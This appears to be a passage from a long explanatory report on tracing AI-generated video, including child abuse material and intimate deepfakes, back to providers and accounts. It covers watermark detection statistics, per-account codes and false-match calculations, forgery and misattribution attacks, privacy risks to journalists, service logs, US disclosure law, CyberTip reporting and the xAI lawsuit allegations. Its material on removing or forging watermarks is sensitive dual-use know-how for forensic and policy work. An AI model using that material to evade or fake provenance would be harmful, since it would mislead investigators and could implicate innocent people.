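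The false-positive rate in that test also matters because Google says people now make about a million verification requests a day. If all those files were unmarked, a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms a day, while the 48-bit rule worked out above would produce about one every three days. Google has told users only that the detector can respond to unmarked content "in very rare cases", in Rijo's paraphrase. That may be good enough for a newsroom, but a court would want the actual rate, which the provider's staff could supply along with the number of bits that matched.

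### Who can run a check

Google introduced its detector in May 2025 (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*), but for more than a year only selected journalists, researchers and other testers could use the dedicated website. Other people could ask Google's Gemini chatbot to look for the mark. Google announced the website as a public service on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao as partners whose marks the detector can read, with Apple to follow.

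The big companies' other detectors mostly cover only each company's own products. EBU Spotlight compared them in September 2026, shortly before Google's website opened to everyone.

| Detector | Whose output it covers | Does it accept video? |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector (October 2026) | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Yes |
| OpenAI's verification tool | OpenAI | No, only still images and sound |
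| Meta's scanner | Meta | Yes, up to 50 MB |
| TikTok's detector | TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools | Yes, up to 100 MB |

Journalists had been working around the gap in OpenAI's tool by uploading screenshots from videos. The SynthID website may make that unnecessary, since it accepts video and detects OpenAI's watermarks, but it can't identify anything OpenAI's models made before the company adopted SynthID, which may include many of the Sora videos still in circulation. According to EBU Spotlight, Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's scanner missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

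To use Google's website, a person signs in and uploads the file. For a video, the detector marks the segments where it found a watermark. Rijo reports that Google deletes the upload after returning the result but keeps a "media signature", a record derived from the file, for 24 hours. The website has daily limits and its terms forbid automated bulk checks, so a social platform would need a separate arrangement with Google to screen everything its users post. Anyone dealing with an intimate deepfake should consider that checking it means sending it to another company. A private person should not upload suspected CSAM, because sending it can be an offence in many countries. They should report it to the police or a hotline instead.

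A positive result means that an AI model using SynthID probably generated or edited the flagged part. If a fact-checker uploads a viral clip of an explosion at a railway station and the detector flags eight seconds in the middle, the fact-checker can report that those eight seconds were very likely generated or edited with an AI tool. They may be entirely generated, or somebody may have added the fire to real footage. The result doesn't identify the account, the prompt or the date, or show whether the person who posted the clip also made it. In Rijo's description, the detector answers either "detected" or "not detected" without naming the company, so the fact-checker may still need to ask which of the four companies it was.

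As with any watermark, a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the video could have come from a generator that doesn't add the watermark, or the copy could be too degraded for the watermark to be detected. According to Rijo, Google advises uploading the best available copy and gathering more than one piece of evidence before deciding.

### Detectors that work without a hidden mark

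In summer 2026 Nvidia introduced a detector for newsrooms and content moderators. It relies on the traces a generator leaves in the picture, and gives a score for each frame and a probability for the whole video. It is meant to work on output from any company's model, but EBU Spotlight had mixed results with the demo version.

Detectors of this kind can identify AI videos correctly by relying on incidental features. If most of the AI videos in the training material have a company's logo in the corner, the software may learn to look for logos. NewsGuard's test of chatbots on Sora videos pointed to the same weakness, and Wang and colleagues designed RobustSora to measure it in dedicated detectors. Their experiment concerns visible watermarks, so it doesn't measure how well invisible ones survive.

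Researchers collected 3,000 real videos and 3,500 generated ones from Sora, Sora 2, Pika, Open-Sora 2 and Kling. They trained or adjusted detectors on real videos and on generated videos that still had their logos, then tested ten detectors on held-back videos. When they removed the logos from the generated videos, all ten detectors recognised fewer of them, by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. When they added a Sora 2 logo to real videos, nine of the ten wrongly flagged more of them as AI-generated. The tenth improved by 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

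Removing a logo also alters the picture, which could itself have lowered the detectors' accuracy. Wang and colleagues checked this by applying the same editing to a logo-free patch of the same size, and accuracy changed by no more than two points. Most of the loss therefore came from the missing logo. Accuracy fell most for Sora 2, by 11 to 14 points, and by only 3 to 6 points for Pika and Open-Sora 2, which suggests that detectors rely most on the most prominent marks. Training that took the logos into account recovered 3 to 4 points.

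The detectors also used other evidence, since they still recognised many videos without the logo, but their accuracy without it was modest. The best of them, DuB3D-FF, recognised 78.4% of generated videos with logos and 69.3% without. It also flagged 13.6% of untouched real videos as AI-generated, compared with a false alarm rate of 3 in 10 million for the 48-bit watermark test.

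## Can a mark identify the account, and should it?

In the teacher's case, the invisible watermark identified only the provider, and the rest of the trace depended on a stored fingerprint and two companies' records. The provider could have shortened the search by hiding a different code in each customer's videos. Its staff would then have read the code from the copy in the parents' chat and looked up the account. But that account would have belonged to the photo-animation app that rented the model, so the provider could not have identified the app's user unless the app had sent it an identifier for each user.

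*Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to trace still images to the account that generated them. The provider assigns each new customer a string of bits, stores it with the account and embeds it in everything the account generates. To trace a copy, the software extracts the bits and compares them with every stored string. It identifies the account with the closest match if enough bits agree.

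A provider could instead give every video its own code. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes watermarks that contain only a reference number for information stored elsewhere. If the number refers to an entry in the service log, the provider can find the account, the prompt and the time in one step.

No major video service appears to have said publicly that its invisible watermark identifies the account. According to Jiang and colleagues, companies that had deployed watermarks, including Google and OpenAI, put the same one in everything they generated. They were mostly describing images, and Google has not published what SynthID's video watermark contains, so outsiders can't rule out an account code. Sora came closest to identifying the account publicly, by including the creator's name in its visible watermark.

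### A million chances of a wrong match

In the 48-bit example, a rule of 41 matching bits kept false alarms to about 3 in 10 million, but the detector compared each video with only one code. With a code for every account, each comparison is another chance for an unmarked video to match by accident. If p is the chance of matching one particular code and N is the number of accounts, then

P(any wrong match) ≤ N × p

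This bound, called the union bound, holds however similar the codes are, because the chance that at least one of several things happens can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances. For codes chosen independently, Jiang and colleagues use a closer formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which gives almost the same answer when N × p is small.

Suppose that a service with a million accounts kept the 41-bit rule. N × p would be 0.31, and the closer formula gives 27%. More than a quarter of unmarked videos would match somebody's account. To keep the chance of any wrong match below one in a million, p has to be below 10⁻¹². A rule of 46 matching bits is too loose:

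(1 + 48 + 1,128) / 2⁴⁸ = 4.2 × 10⁻¹²

A rule of 47 is strict enough:

(1 + 48) / 2⁴⁸ = 1.7 × 10⁻¹³

The provider therefore has to require 47 of the 48 bits to match, which allows only one error, whereas simple detection allowed seven. Video Seal recovered 97% of its bits after a crop to half the picture. At that rate, a 48-bit code would have between one and two errors on average, so the provider would often fail to identify the account after an edit that hardly affects simple detection.

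A longer code restores much of the tolerance. The table shows how many bits must match to keep the chance of any wrong match below one in a million.

| Length of the code | One code for the whole service | A million account codes | A billion video codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 41 (85%) | 47 (98%) | Impossible |
| 96 bits | 72 (75%) | 82 (85%) | 86 (90%) |
| 512 bits | About 61% | About 66% | About 68% |

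With 96 bits and a million accounts, the provider can accept a match with up to 14 wrong bits. Video Seal reads an average of 89% of bits correctly after combined compression, cropping and darkening, which would be enough to identify many accounts. Under heavy H.265 compression the average falls to 76%, which usually would not be enough. With 48 bits and a billion codes, even a perfect match is too likely to be a coincidence.

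A provider can't keep lengthening the code, though, because the same faint signal must then carry more bits. Jiang and colleagues found slightly fewer correct attributions at 80 bits than at 64 with one older image watermark.

The provider can also shorten the list of suspects. If other evidence shows that only a thousand accounts could have made the video, a match on 44 of the 48 bits is enough. The staff should settle that list before they read the code, because narrowing it afterwards to fit a likely suspect does not make a chance match less likely.

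A marked video can also lead to the wrong account if two customers have similar codes. Jiang and colleagues therefore choose each new code to be as different as possible from the existing ones, using an approximate search because an exact one would take too long. Among 100,000 codes of 64 bits, the closest pair agreed on about 50 bits and differed on 14. The software would have to misread at least seven of those 14 before the wrong code matched as well as the right one. Their rule requires at least 58 matching bits, so a copy with six or fewer errors always leads to the right account.

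In tests with 100,000 accounts, the team traced unaltered images to the right account more than 94% of the time, even for the customer with the lowest rate. Fewer than one customer in a thousand had a rate below 98%. Average rates stayed close to 100% with a million accounts, and JPEG compression caused a sharp drop only when it visibly degraded the picture. But the images were only 128 pixels across, and the team did not test video.

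Jiang and colleagues also calculate that a service with 100 million accounts would still attribute nearly all its own images correctly. But at that size, if the bits from unmarked images behave like coin tosses, the 58-bit rule would falsely match about one unmarked image in 2,200 to a customer. Their test used 1,000 images that were not AI-generated, too few to measure a rate that low. A provider of that size would need a stricter rule or a longer code before naming a customer to anyone.

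### Scaling up to video

People trim, splice and reorder videos, and a popular service may generate millions of them. *SPDMark* (Fares, Tastan and Nandakumar, 2025) deals mainly with the editing. It hides the code by slightly adjusting the decoder, the part of a generator that turns the model's internal representation into frames. Each of 14 blocks in the decoder has four alternative adjustments. Choosing one of four encodes two bits, so the 14 choices encode 28 bits, or about 268 million combinations. A provider can switch to a new key at any time without retraining. Training took about eight hours on one graphics processor, and marking adds less than 5% to decoding time.

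Each frame gets a different code, which the software calculates from the video's secret key K and the frame's number t:

code for frame t = first 28 bits of H(K, t)

H is a cryptographic hash, so nobody can predict the codes without the key. To check a copy, the software extracts 28 bits from every frame, recalculates the expected codes, and pairs frames with codes to maximize their total agreement. It accepts a frame if enough of its bits agree, and accepts the video if enough frames pass. The pairing also shows which frames someone removed, inserted or moved.

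SPDMark recovered 99.5% of the bits from undamaged videos made with one version of Stable Video Diffusion and 98.8% from those made with ModelScope. After Fares and colleagues deleted half the frames at random, it recovered 98.8% and 96.9%, respectively. In a simulated screen recording, SPDMark recovered 83.7% and 82.1% of the bits, while a 256-bit version of Video Seal recovered 59.8% and 51.1%. VideoShield did slightly better than SPDMark on ModelScope, at 85.3%, but much worse on Stable Video Diffusion.

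SPDMark's percentages are somewhat inflated because they count only the frames that passed the matching test, so a frame with an unreadable code doesn't lower the score. The clips were also short, at 16 or 25 frames.

The main difficulty in finding an unknown account is that whoever checks the video must already have the account's key. A provider with a million account keys would have to repeat the pairing for each one. Because the software picks the most favourable pairing, accidental agreement is also more likely than it would be with coin tosses. Fares and colleagues found no false matches at their default settings, but a provider would have to test far more unmarked videos before relying on a one-in-a-million false-match rate. SPDMark is therefore better suited to confirming that a suspected account made a video than to searching a customer list.

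VideoShield needs the stored key and message for each video, so a provider with an unidentified video must try them all, and the work grows with every video the service makes. *SIGMark* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this search by using one set of keys for the entire service. Like VideoShield, it hides the message in the generator's starting noise. With ordinary encryption, the same keys and message would always produce the same pattern in the noise, making a customer's videos less varied. SIGMark instead uses an error-correcting code that turns one message into a different random-looking pattern each time.

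The decoder can then read the message without a list of customers or videos. Decoding takes about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, plus the time to run the generator backwards, and doesn't take longer as the service makes more videos. This saving matters most for marks in the starting noise. A scheme like that of Jiang and colleagues gains less from it, because it can already compare an extracted string with a million short codes in a fraction of a second.

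Missing frames are a particular problem for marks in video from recent generators, which typically decode frames in groups of four. If someone deletes one frame, all the later groups are misaligned. SIGMark splits the video into continuous pieces at breaks in the motion, then uses its keys to test different starting points in each piece until it finds where a group begins. With 30 frames inserted into a video, SIGMark recovered 87% of the bits with this realignment. Without it, SIGMark recovered 53%, little better than guessing.

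SIGMark recovered 95.8% of the bits in a 512-bit message from videos that the HunyuanVideo model made from text, and 98.1% from those it made from images. The next table shows a harder test on the image-based videos, with 8,192 bits in each and 30 frames altered.

| Change to the video | SIGMark | VideoShield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 99% |
| 30 frames dropped at random | 81% | 89% |
| 30 frames inserted | 87% | 84% |
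| 30 frames clipped out | 85% | 83% |

The comparison somewhat favored VideoShield, which had access to the original messages. Even so, the results don't show that SIGMark is more robust in general. SIGMark's clearest advantage is that it works without those messages.

Compression reduced SIGMark's accuracy with the shorter message from 98% to 84%. Zhu and colleagues explain that decoding becomes guesswork once the number of damaged bits passes a certain point, so the 84% is probably an average of many good readings and some useless ones. A provider could handle this by using a shorter message, such as a number between one and a million, which takes only 20 bits. That leaves most of the 512 bits for repetition and for check digits that reveal a failed reading, which matter because a wrong account number is much worse for tracing than none.

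### Marks that point to an innocent account

Someone may also put a mark where it doesn't belong. Young and colleagues list misattribution as one of the main kinds of attack on watermarks and provenance data, in which a person alters a file so that it appears to come from somebody who didn't make it. If the whole service shares one watermark, the company gets the blame, but if each account has its own code, a customer could come under suspicion of making CSAM.

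Jiang and colleagues say that anyone with full access to the watermarking system can easily forge a mark, but they consider such access unlikely. An outsider has a harder task because they don't know the victim's code. In research that Jiang and colleagues review, a forgery technique worked against several image watermarks that use the same pattern whatever the picture shows, but it failed against newer ones that adapt the pattern to the picture. These results may not apply to video.

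A code can mislead even if nobody forges it. Suppose a customer generates a harmless clip of a woman walking on a beach, and a stranger uses another tool to turn it into an intimate deepfake. If the code survives, it correctly identifies the customer as the source of the original clip, but the customer did nothing wrong. Young and colleagues describe a similar problem with genuine photographs. A small AI edit can give a real picture an accurate AI mark, which people then use to dismiss the whole picture as fake.

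The provider should therefore treat the code as a reason to check its records. If the account never requested anything resembling the suspect video, someone may have forged the mark or reworked a different video. A stored copy or a fingerprint of the original output makes this comparison much easier.

Young and colleagues set a stricter standard for telling the public where a file came from. The file must have a valid C2PA manifest, or a watermark that leads to one, and the hash in the manifest must match the file. Of the 60 combinations of test results they considered, 20 met this standard. A re-encoded copy can never meet it. They suggest letting forensic investigators see matches that fall short of the standard, but not displaying those matches to the public. That rule is sensible for account codes too.

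They also warn that attackers can exploit a public detector, and recommend safeguards such as several watermarks or separate keys. A service could use one mark that anyone can check to show that its model made the video, and a second, private mark to identify the account. Forgers could not check whether they had imitated the private mark correctly.

### Tracing a video that has no mark

The traces a generator leaves in the picture can at best identify the model, not the account. If a watermark names one company but the traces look like those of another company's generator, the investigator has reason to suspect that the watermark is forged.

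The 95% accuracy that Kundu and colleagues reported for 19 generators depended heavily on training the system to focus on the pairs of videos it was worst at telling apart. A milder version of this training reached only 70.31%.

A classifier of this kind chooses from a fixed list, so it will attribute a video from a new generator to an old one unless its designers add a "none of these" option. Kundu and colleagues found that unfamiliar generators also leave distinctive patterns over time, which appear when the software averages its measurements over several videos from the same source. This could help police link a collection of videos to one unknown tool, but it is less useful for a single clip.

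*Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* describes software that compares a suspect video with reference videos from each known source, so an investigator can add a new generator by adding samples, without retraining. It is not yet accurate enough for casework. In a test with very few reference videos, apparently one from each of nine sources, the closest match came from the right source in 32.8% of cases on average, compared with about 11% for guessing. (The 20.5% in the paper's abstract appears to be its gain over rival methods, since the list of contributions describes it that way.) Among the generators, results ranged from 11.6% for Pika to 56.3% for the best. Only 8.5% of real videos had another real video as their closest match, so an investigator who relied on the closest match alone would have attributed most of the genuine footage to an AI model.

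*ImageAttributionBench* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in existing methods for still images, which struggle with degraded files and with subjects that differ from those in their training material. Harmful videos often present both problems, because people recompress them repeatedly and researchers can't lawfully build ordinary training collections of CSAM.

### Could a code expose a journalist's source?

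A system that can identify the maker of an intimate deepfake can also identify a dissident who made a satirical video of a minister. The human rights group WITNESS has supported AI transparency rules and helped develop provenance standards, but it has also studied this danger. Its *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* examines how governments and others could misuse these systems. About thirty experts reviewed the paper's seven scenarios, according to WITNESS's *reclaiming trust together* (2026).

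Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes one of the scenarios. A documentary filmmaker installs C2PA-compatible software because her distributors require it, and enters her name and email address. The software attaches her account details to every exported file by default, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced menu. Months later she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, but the file contains her name.

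WITNESS also warns that a government could require journalists to register their identity before publishing, and that this would need no change to the C2PA standard. In the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon find that the standard lets people redact some kinds of information but not others. They quote C2PA's own assessment of possible harms, where C2PA acknowledges that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases.

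Supporters of account codes can reply that a code needn't contain a name. Jiang and colleagues suggest that only the provider or another trusted body should be able to check whose code it is. Such a code would have protected the filmmaker from accidental exposure, because the organisation that received her clip would have found no name in it. Her case also involved real footage and identity data in the credentials, so a code that a generator adds only to its own output would not have affected her. But real footage can also pass through a generator. If a journalist uses an AI service to disguise a witness's face, the resulting video might have a code.

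The reply is weaker when a government can compel the provider to look up the code. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) gives the example of a photographer who documents human rights abuses. The news agency wants to certify that the pictures come from one of its photographers without being able to tell which one, so that nobody can force it to reveal the name. An account code gives the provider the ability that this agency wants to avoid having.

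A permanent account code also lets anyone who can read it see that two videos came from the same account, even without knowing whose it is. If one video reveals the owner's name, all the others lose their anonymity too. A new random code for each video prevents this, because only the provider's records connect the codes. This requires more bits, as the column for a billion videos shows, but with a 512-bit message the difference is small.

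Account codes won't catch everyone, either. Writing for WITNESS in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?*, Castellanos and Santos (2026) say that most content still has no provenance data. Someone determined to make abusive material can look for a generator that adds no mark, while a journalist using an ordinary commercial service will get whatever mark it adds. Account codes are therefore most likely to catch careless offenders and people who don't know the codes exist. That group may include many people who make intimate deepfakes of someone they know, so the codes could still help victims considerably.

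On balance, a hosted generator of realistic video has a good case for using such codes, provided that it gives each video a new code, keeps the detector private and requires a proper legal basis before it identifies anyone. The case is much weaker for cameras and newsroom software, where the codes would mostly track people who record real events. Young and colleagues urge lawmakers to treat privacy as a critical part of any provenance law, while leaving people free to attach their names deliberately. A time limit on the records would also help, because once the provider deletes the table linking codes to accounts, not even the provider can use the codes in circulating videos to identify anyone.

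## What do a service's logs show, and who can get them?

An account code or stored fingerprint is useful only while the provider still has the matching entry in its service log. That entry may link the video to a prompt, a payment and a network address. Only the provider's staff can search the log, so police and victims need either the provider's help or a legal power to compel it.

### What the log can contain

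| Record | What it can help to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email address, phone number, date of birth | Who registered the account | The user may have typed in false details |
| Payment | A cardholder or bank account | Free accounts have none, and the card may be stolen |
| Network address and time | Which internet connection the user had | Several people may share the connection, or a relay service may hide it |
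| Device and session data | Whether one device made several requests | Someone else may have used the device |
| Prompt and earlier refusals | What the user wanted | An app in between may have reworded the prompt |
| Uploaded photo | Who the victim is, and who had the picture | Anyone could have copied a public photo |
| Output or its fingerprint | That this request produced this video | The provider may have deleted it |

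A network address (IP address) alone may not identify a customer. Internet companies reassign addresses, so the police need the exact time and time zone of the request to find out which customer had the address. Mobile operators also put many customers behind one address at the same moment and distinguish them by a port number, which a provider may not record. Meta and Snapchat promised in 2026 to add port numbers to their abuse reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*. xAI's letter to the same committee, signed by Fernández (2026), mentions network addresses and session data but no port numbers.

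The uploaded photo can be a better lead than the name on the account. If it is a private family picture, only a few people could have had it.

### From a clip to a log entry

OpenAI said in March 2026 that its internal image and audio search for Sora had "high accuracy" and built on systems it already used for ChatGPT's images and the first Sora. It did not give an accuracy figure or explain the method.

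The provider usually prepares for this kind of search when the video is generated. Its software picks some frames, perhaps one per second, and reduces each to a list of numbers that describes its main shapes and colours. It does something similar with the sound. Unlike the hash in a C2PA manifest, these numbers should change only slightly when someone compresses the video. The provider stores them with the number of the log entry.

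To look up a suspect clip, the software computes the numbers again and searches for stored frames that are close to them. If x and y are the descriptions of two frames, with m numbers each, a common measure of distance is

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₘ − yₘ)²]

and two frames match if d is below a limit that the provider has chosen.

Suppose a service has stored ten frames from each of 100 million videos, a billion frames in total. If an unrelated frame has a one-in-100-million chance of matching by accident, a single frame from the suspect clip will produce about ten false matches. The software can discard most of them by requiring several frames to match the same video in the same order. Neighbouring frames look alike, though, so ten matching frames are much weaker evidence than ten independent matches.

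Near-duplicates are harder to trace because two users who animate the same celebrity photograph with similar prompts may get almost the same video, and the search may then return both of their log entries. The provider's staff should compare the clip with the stored outputs before the provider names an account. They can't do this if the provider has kept only the fingerprints.

### How long do the records last?

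The periods companies publish measure different things. Google's two-day and seven-day limits for developers are how long customers have to retrieve their work, while Fernández says xAI preserves the data in its child-abuse reports for 12 months. OpenAI's safety page for Sora gives no period. A company can delete the customer's copy within days and keep the log for much longer, or delete both and keep the fingerprint, so none of these figures shows when a trace becomes impossible.

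Some AI companies also offer business customers a no-retention arrangement, in which the company does not store prompts or outputs after answering a request. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. But if the photo-animation app in the teacher's case had used such an arrangement, and it had covered fingerprints, the provider could not have matched the video to the app's request, and the app's own log would have been the only record of the prompt. An investigator who hears that a company keeps nothing should ask about fingerprints, billing records and requests that the safety filters flagged, because the contract may treat these differently.

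### Warrants, subpoenas and lawsuits

Many of the large video services are American, and the main US law on disclosure is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that carry messages or that store or process data for the public. A hosted video generator fits the second description reasonably well, although Congress wrote the act long before such services existed.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can yield |
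|---|---|---|
| Criminal subpoena, a demand that usually needs no judge's approval | Police and prosecutors | Name, contact details, login times, network addresses, means of payment |
| Court order | Police and prosecutors who show specific facts that make the records relevant | Other records about the account, but not its contents |
| Warrant | Police who convince a judge that they have probable cause | Contents as well, including prompts, uploaded photos and videos |
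| Civil subpoena | Someone who has brought a lawsuit | Account details, but generally not contents |
| CyberTip, a report of suspected child sexual exploitation | The provider, which sends it without waiting for a request | Whatever the provider includes |

A victim who doesn't know the user's name can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for permission to subpoena the provider. The provider can then hand over the account holder's name and network address, but the act generally prevents it from giving a private litigant the prompt. Once the victim has identified the user, the court can order the user to produce the prompt.

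A network address leads only to an internet company, which will want a separate order. In the teacher's case, the lawyer would have needed records from the provider, then the app's company, then the internet company, and each request depended on the previous answer. This can easily take longer than the thirty days the app's company kept prompts. Police can have the records preserved first, because the act lets a government agency require a company to keep what it has for 90 days and renew the demand for another 90. A private lawyer can ask a company to preserve records but can't require it under the act. If the app's company is abroad, the police may also need help from the authorities there.

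### What a CyberTip has to contain

A CyberTip goes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit that passes reports to the police. Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code sets out providers' duty to send one, and PolicyRisk's *§2258A Reporting Requirements of Providers* reproduces the full text.

The section applies to apparent offences involving child pornography (the statute's term), child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. A provider must report as soon as reasonably possible after it has "actual knowledge" of the facts. If it learns only that a child pornography offence may be planned or imminent, it can report but doesn't have to. The section doesn't cover intimate deepfakes of adults or false news footage, so the teacher's case would not lead to a CyberTip.

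Only two things are compulsory in a report: the provider's own contact details, down to a fax number, and the facts or circumstances that point to an offence. The statute also lists the details that would help the police find someone, but says that a report may include them "at the sole discretion of the provider". These are:

- the user's email address, network address, payment information and other identifying details, including any that the user supplied
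- when and how the user uploaded, sent or received the material, with the time zone
- the user's location, or at least an area code or postcode
- the images or videos themselves
- the complete communication that contained them, with any attached files

A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or $600,000 if it has fewer. For repeat offences, the limits rise to $1,000,000 and $850,000. But the fine is for not reporting, so a provider that sends a report with very little information has probably done what the section requires. Shehan (2026), testifying to the US Senate for NCMEC, said the law does not require platforms to send timely, substantive or consistent information. In its policy statement *Briefly*, NCMEC asks for legislative incentives for providers to include details of the user and the child.

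The rules on preservation are stricter. The U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) requires a provider to preserve the contents of a report for one year, up from 90 days, and allows it to keep them longer. The provider must also preserve other reasonably accessible files that could give context about the material or the person. A provider that reports one picture therefore can't freely delete that user's related outputs.

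The duty to preserve records under Section 2258A starts only when the provider reports. Suppose a service deletes outputs after seven days, and its staff confirm a complaint about a video on day ten. Once they report it, they must preserve what is left, which may be the account details and a fingerprint of the video, but the video itself is gone. Section 2258A sets no minimum period for keeping unreported records.

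### How a provider comes to know

The section expressly does not require providers to monitor users or scan for abuse, but many do. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes of known abuse material with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Those hashes won't match a newly generated video or an ordinary family photograph uploaded to make one, so the provider has to rely on classifiers that assess the prompt or the picture, or on a complaint.

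Automated scans of training data also lead to reports, many of which can be false alarms. Amazon AI Services sent NCMEC about 1.1 million reports in 2025, none of which the police could act on. Amazon said it had scanned training data from third parties and so had no information for an actionable report, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. After human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 of the reports and found that the other 99.6% were false positives, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

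Human review also affects what the police can do with a report. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. Another appeals court had been more permissive a year earlier. Both cases involved copies of known material. A newly generated video has no earlier copy to match, so it is more important that someone at the provider looks at it before reporting it.

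Amazon's reports also distort the totals. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, and its *The Work Never Stops* sorts those that did not come from Amazon into categories that add up to about 330,000. More than 7,000 of these concerned users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM, and more than 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it from an uploaded file and a prompt. In more than 133,000, or about 40%, NCMEC could not tell how the technology had been used. This last group is more worrying for tracing, because when a report doesn't show what the AI tool did, police have little reason to ask for one log entry over another.

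NCMEC needs to know where a user is to refer a report to the local police force that would investigate. If it can't work out the location, it can still make the report available to US federal agencies. NCMEC found that 77% of its 2025 reports involved users outside the United States, and that 14% had an unknown origin. Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software, sent 2,838 reports in 2025, and none contained usable location information, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

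### The Jane Doe 4 allegations

A lawsuit against xAI gives the most detailed public account of a weak CyberTip, although no court has tested it. In July 2026 a Wyoming woman, called Jane Doe 4 in court papers, joined a proposed class action that three Tennessee teenagers started in March. She alleges that her stepfather uploaded to Grok a photograph of her taken when she was about 11 and used it to make sexual abuse images (Mullick, 2026, *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images*).

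The complaint alleges that the stepfather made about 7,000 images and videos from one photograph, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Other reports mention only images, so it is unclear how much of the material was video. xAI allegedly sent NCMEC one tip about his stepdaughter, in February 2026, after he asked for a scene of rape by several men.

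Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the tip alerted the police. But it allegedly contained only the original, innocent photograph, with no generated material or network address. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports a further claim that xAI did not respond when the police asked for the generated images and the address. Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs' law firm, says this held up the investigation for weeks. The stepfather died in March, two days after the police searched his devices, so the tip and the search were at most two months apart. Because he died, no criminal trial will test the evidence against him.

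If all of this is true, xAI still may not have broken the reporting rule in section 2258A, because the statute let it decide whether to include the network address and the images. But from February, the preservation rule required xAI to keep any related images that were reasonably accessible, even if it had left them out of the tip. If xAI deleted them, or can't say whether it did, the plaintiffs would have a stronger complaint than the thin report alone gives them.

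The unanswered requests are harder to judge, because it is unclear from published accounts whether the police sent a subpoena or a warrant or simply asked. A company can properly insist on a warrant before releasing a user's prompts and pictures, but a subpoena would normally have been enough for the network address. A provider that wants formal papers can say so within a day, so not replying at all would be hard to defend however the police made the request. The plaintiffs can now use civil discovery to request xAI's correspondence with the police, which should show what xAI received and when.

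xAI did not respond to requests for comment from NPR, CyberScoop or TechCrunch, and NCMEC declined to discuss the case. The lawsuit also attacks the design of Grok's safeguards, which is a separate question from how xAI handled the tip.

### Were 90% of xAI's tips unusable?

According to Lieff Cabraser, the complaint alleges that by early 2026 NCMEC had found 90% of xAI's tips "not actionable" because xAI declined to include information that would help police locate users. NCMEC's own findings support the 90% figure but not all of the description of those tips.

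xAI sent over 135,000 reports in 2025. According to a summary the Senate Judiciary Committee published in April 2026, more than 90% of them were "originally deemed inactionable due to limited user information". NCMEC met xAI's staff about the problem and eventually raised it with X Corp., and xAI then resubmitted all its past reports with more user details, including locations. NCMEC told the committee that xAI's reporting had improved but could improve further.

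In his letter of 22 April 2026, Fernández gives xAI's version. He writes that NCMEC raised the missing details in late 2025, that xAI promptly arranged a meeting, and that by 10 January it had resubmitted reports for 28,255 users. He also says that every report from 2026 contains more data, including names, email addresses and phone numbers where available, and that xAI has added network addresses. NCMEC and xAI agree that xAI fixed the reports but differ on how willingly it did so, since NCMEC says it went past xAI's staff to their superiors.

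NCMEC's annual report lists xAI among companies for which more than half of the 2025 reports lacked enough information to determine where the offence took place, but says xAI's reporting improved significantly in early 2026. By August, NCMEC was describing xAI reports that included the user's name, date of birth, email address and "registration or login IP address", as well as the prompt where relevant. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, "the majority of reports" included location information.

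The 90% figure therefore fairly describes xAI's 2025 reports as the company first sent them. It is misleading for early 2026, when xAI had already resubmitted the old reports, and it can't show what the February tip about Jane Doe 4 contained.

xAI's letter doesn't disprove her account either. Fernández wrote it almost three months before she joined the lawsuit, and he doesn't say when xAI began adding network addresses. His phrase "the majority of reports" also means that some tips could lack a location. If her allegations are correct, the tip about her was incomplete even though xAI had rebuilt its reporting system, and the police then asked for the missing details and didn't get them, a problem that improving the average report doesn't solve.

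### When the service has closed

OpenAI's closure notice for Sora says only that the product is no longer available, without mentioning the logs, the stored fingerprints or the internal search. OpenAI still exists, so the police can serve a warrant on it, but they can obtain only what the company has kept.

Section 2258A requires OpenAI to preserve the contents of a CSAM report and related files for one year. If OpenAI sent a CyberTip on 25 April 2026, the day before Sora closed, it would have to keep them until 25 April 2027. The requirement doesn't cover intimate deepfakes of adults or CSAM that nobody had noticed, so an investigator who finds an old Sora clip should have the police send a preservation demand immediately. In the same letter, the police should ask whether OpenAI can still run its image and audio search. Without that search, staff would have to look for one video among millions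 of log entries, perhaps without even a date.

A small app's logs are more likely to be lost, because the company may disappear along with the service. If the app runs on rented servers, the hosting firm may delete its data once the company stops paying. The provider whose model the app used may then have the only surviving record, and it probably never had the users' names.

### When the account belongs to someone else

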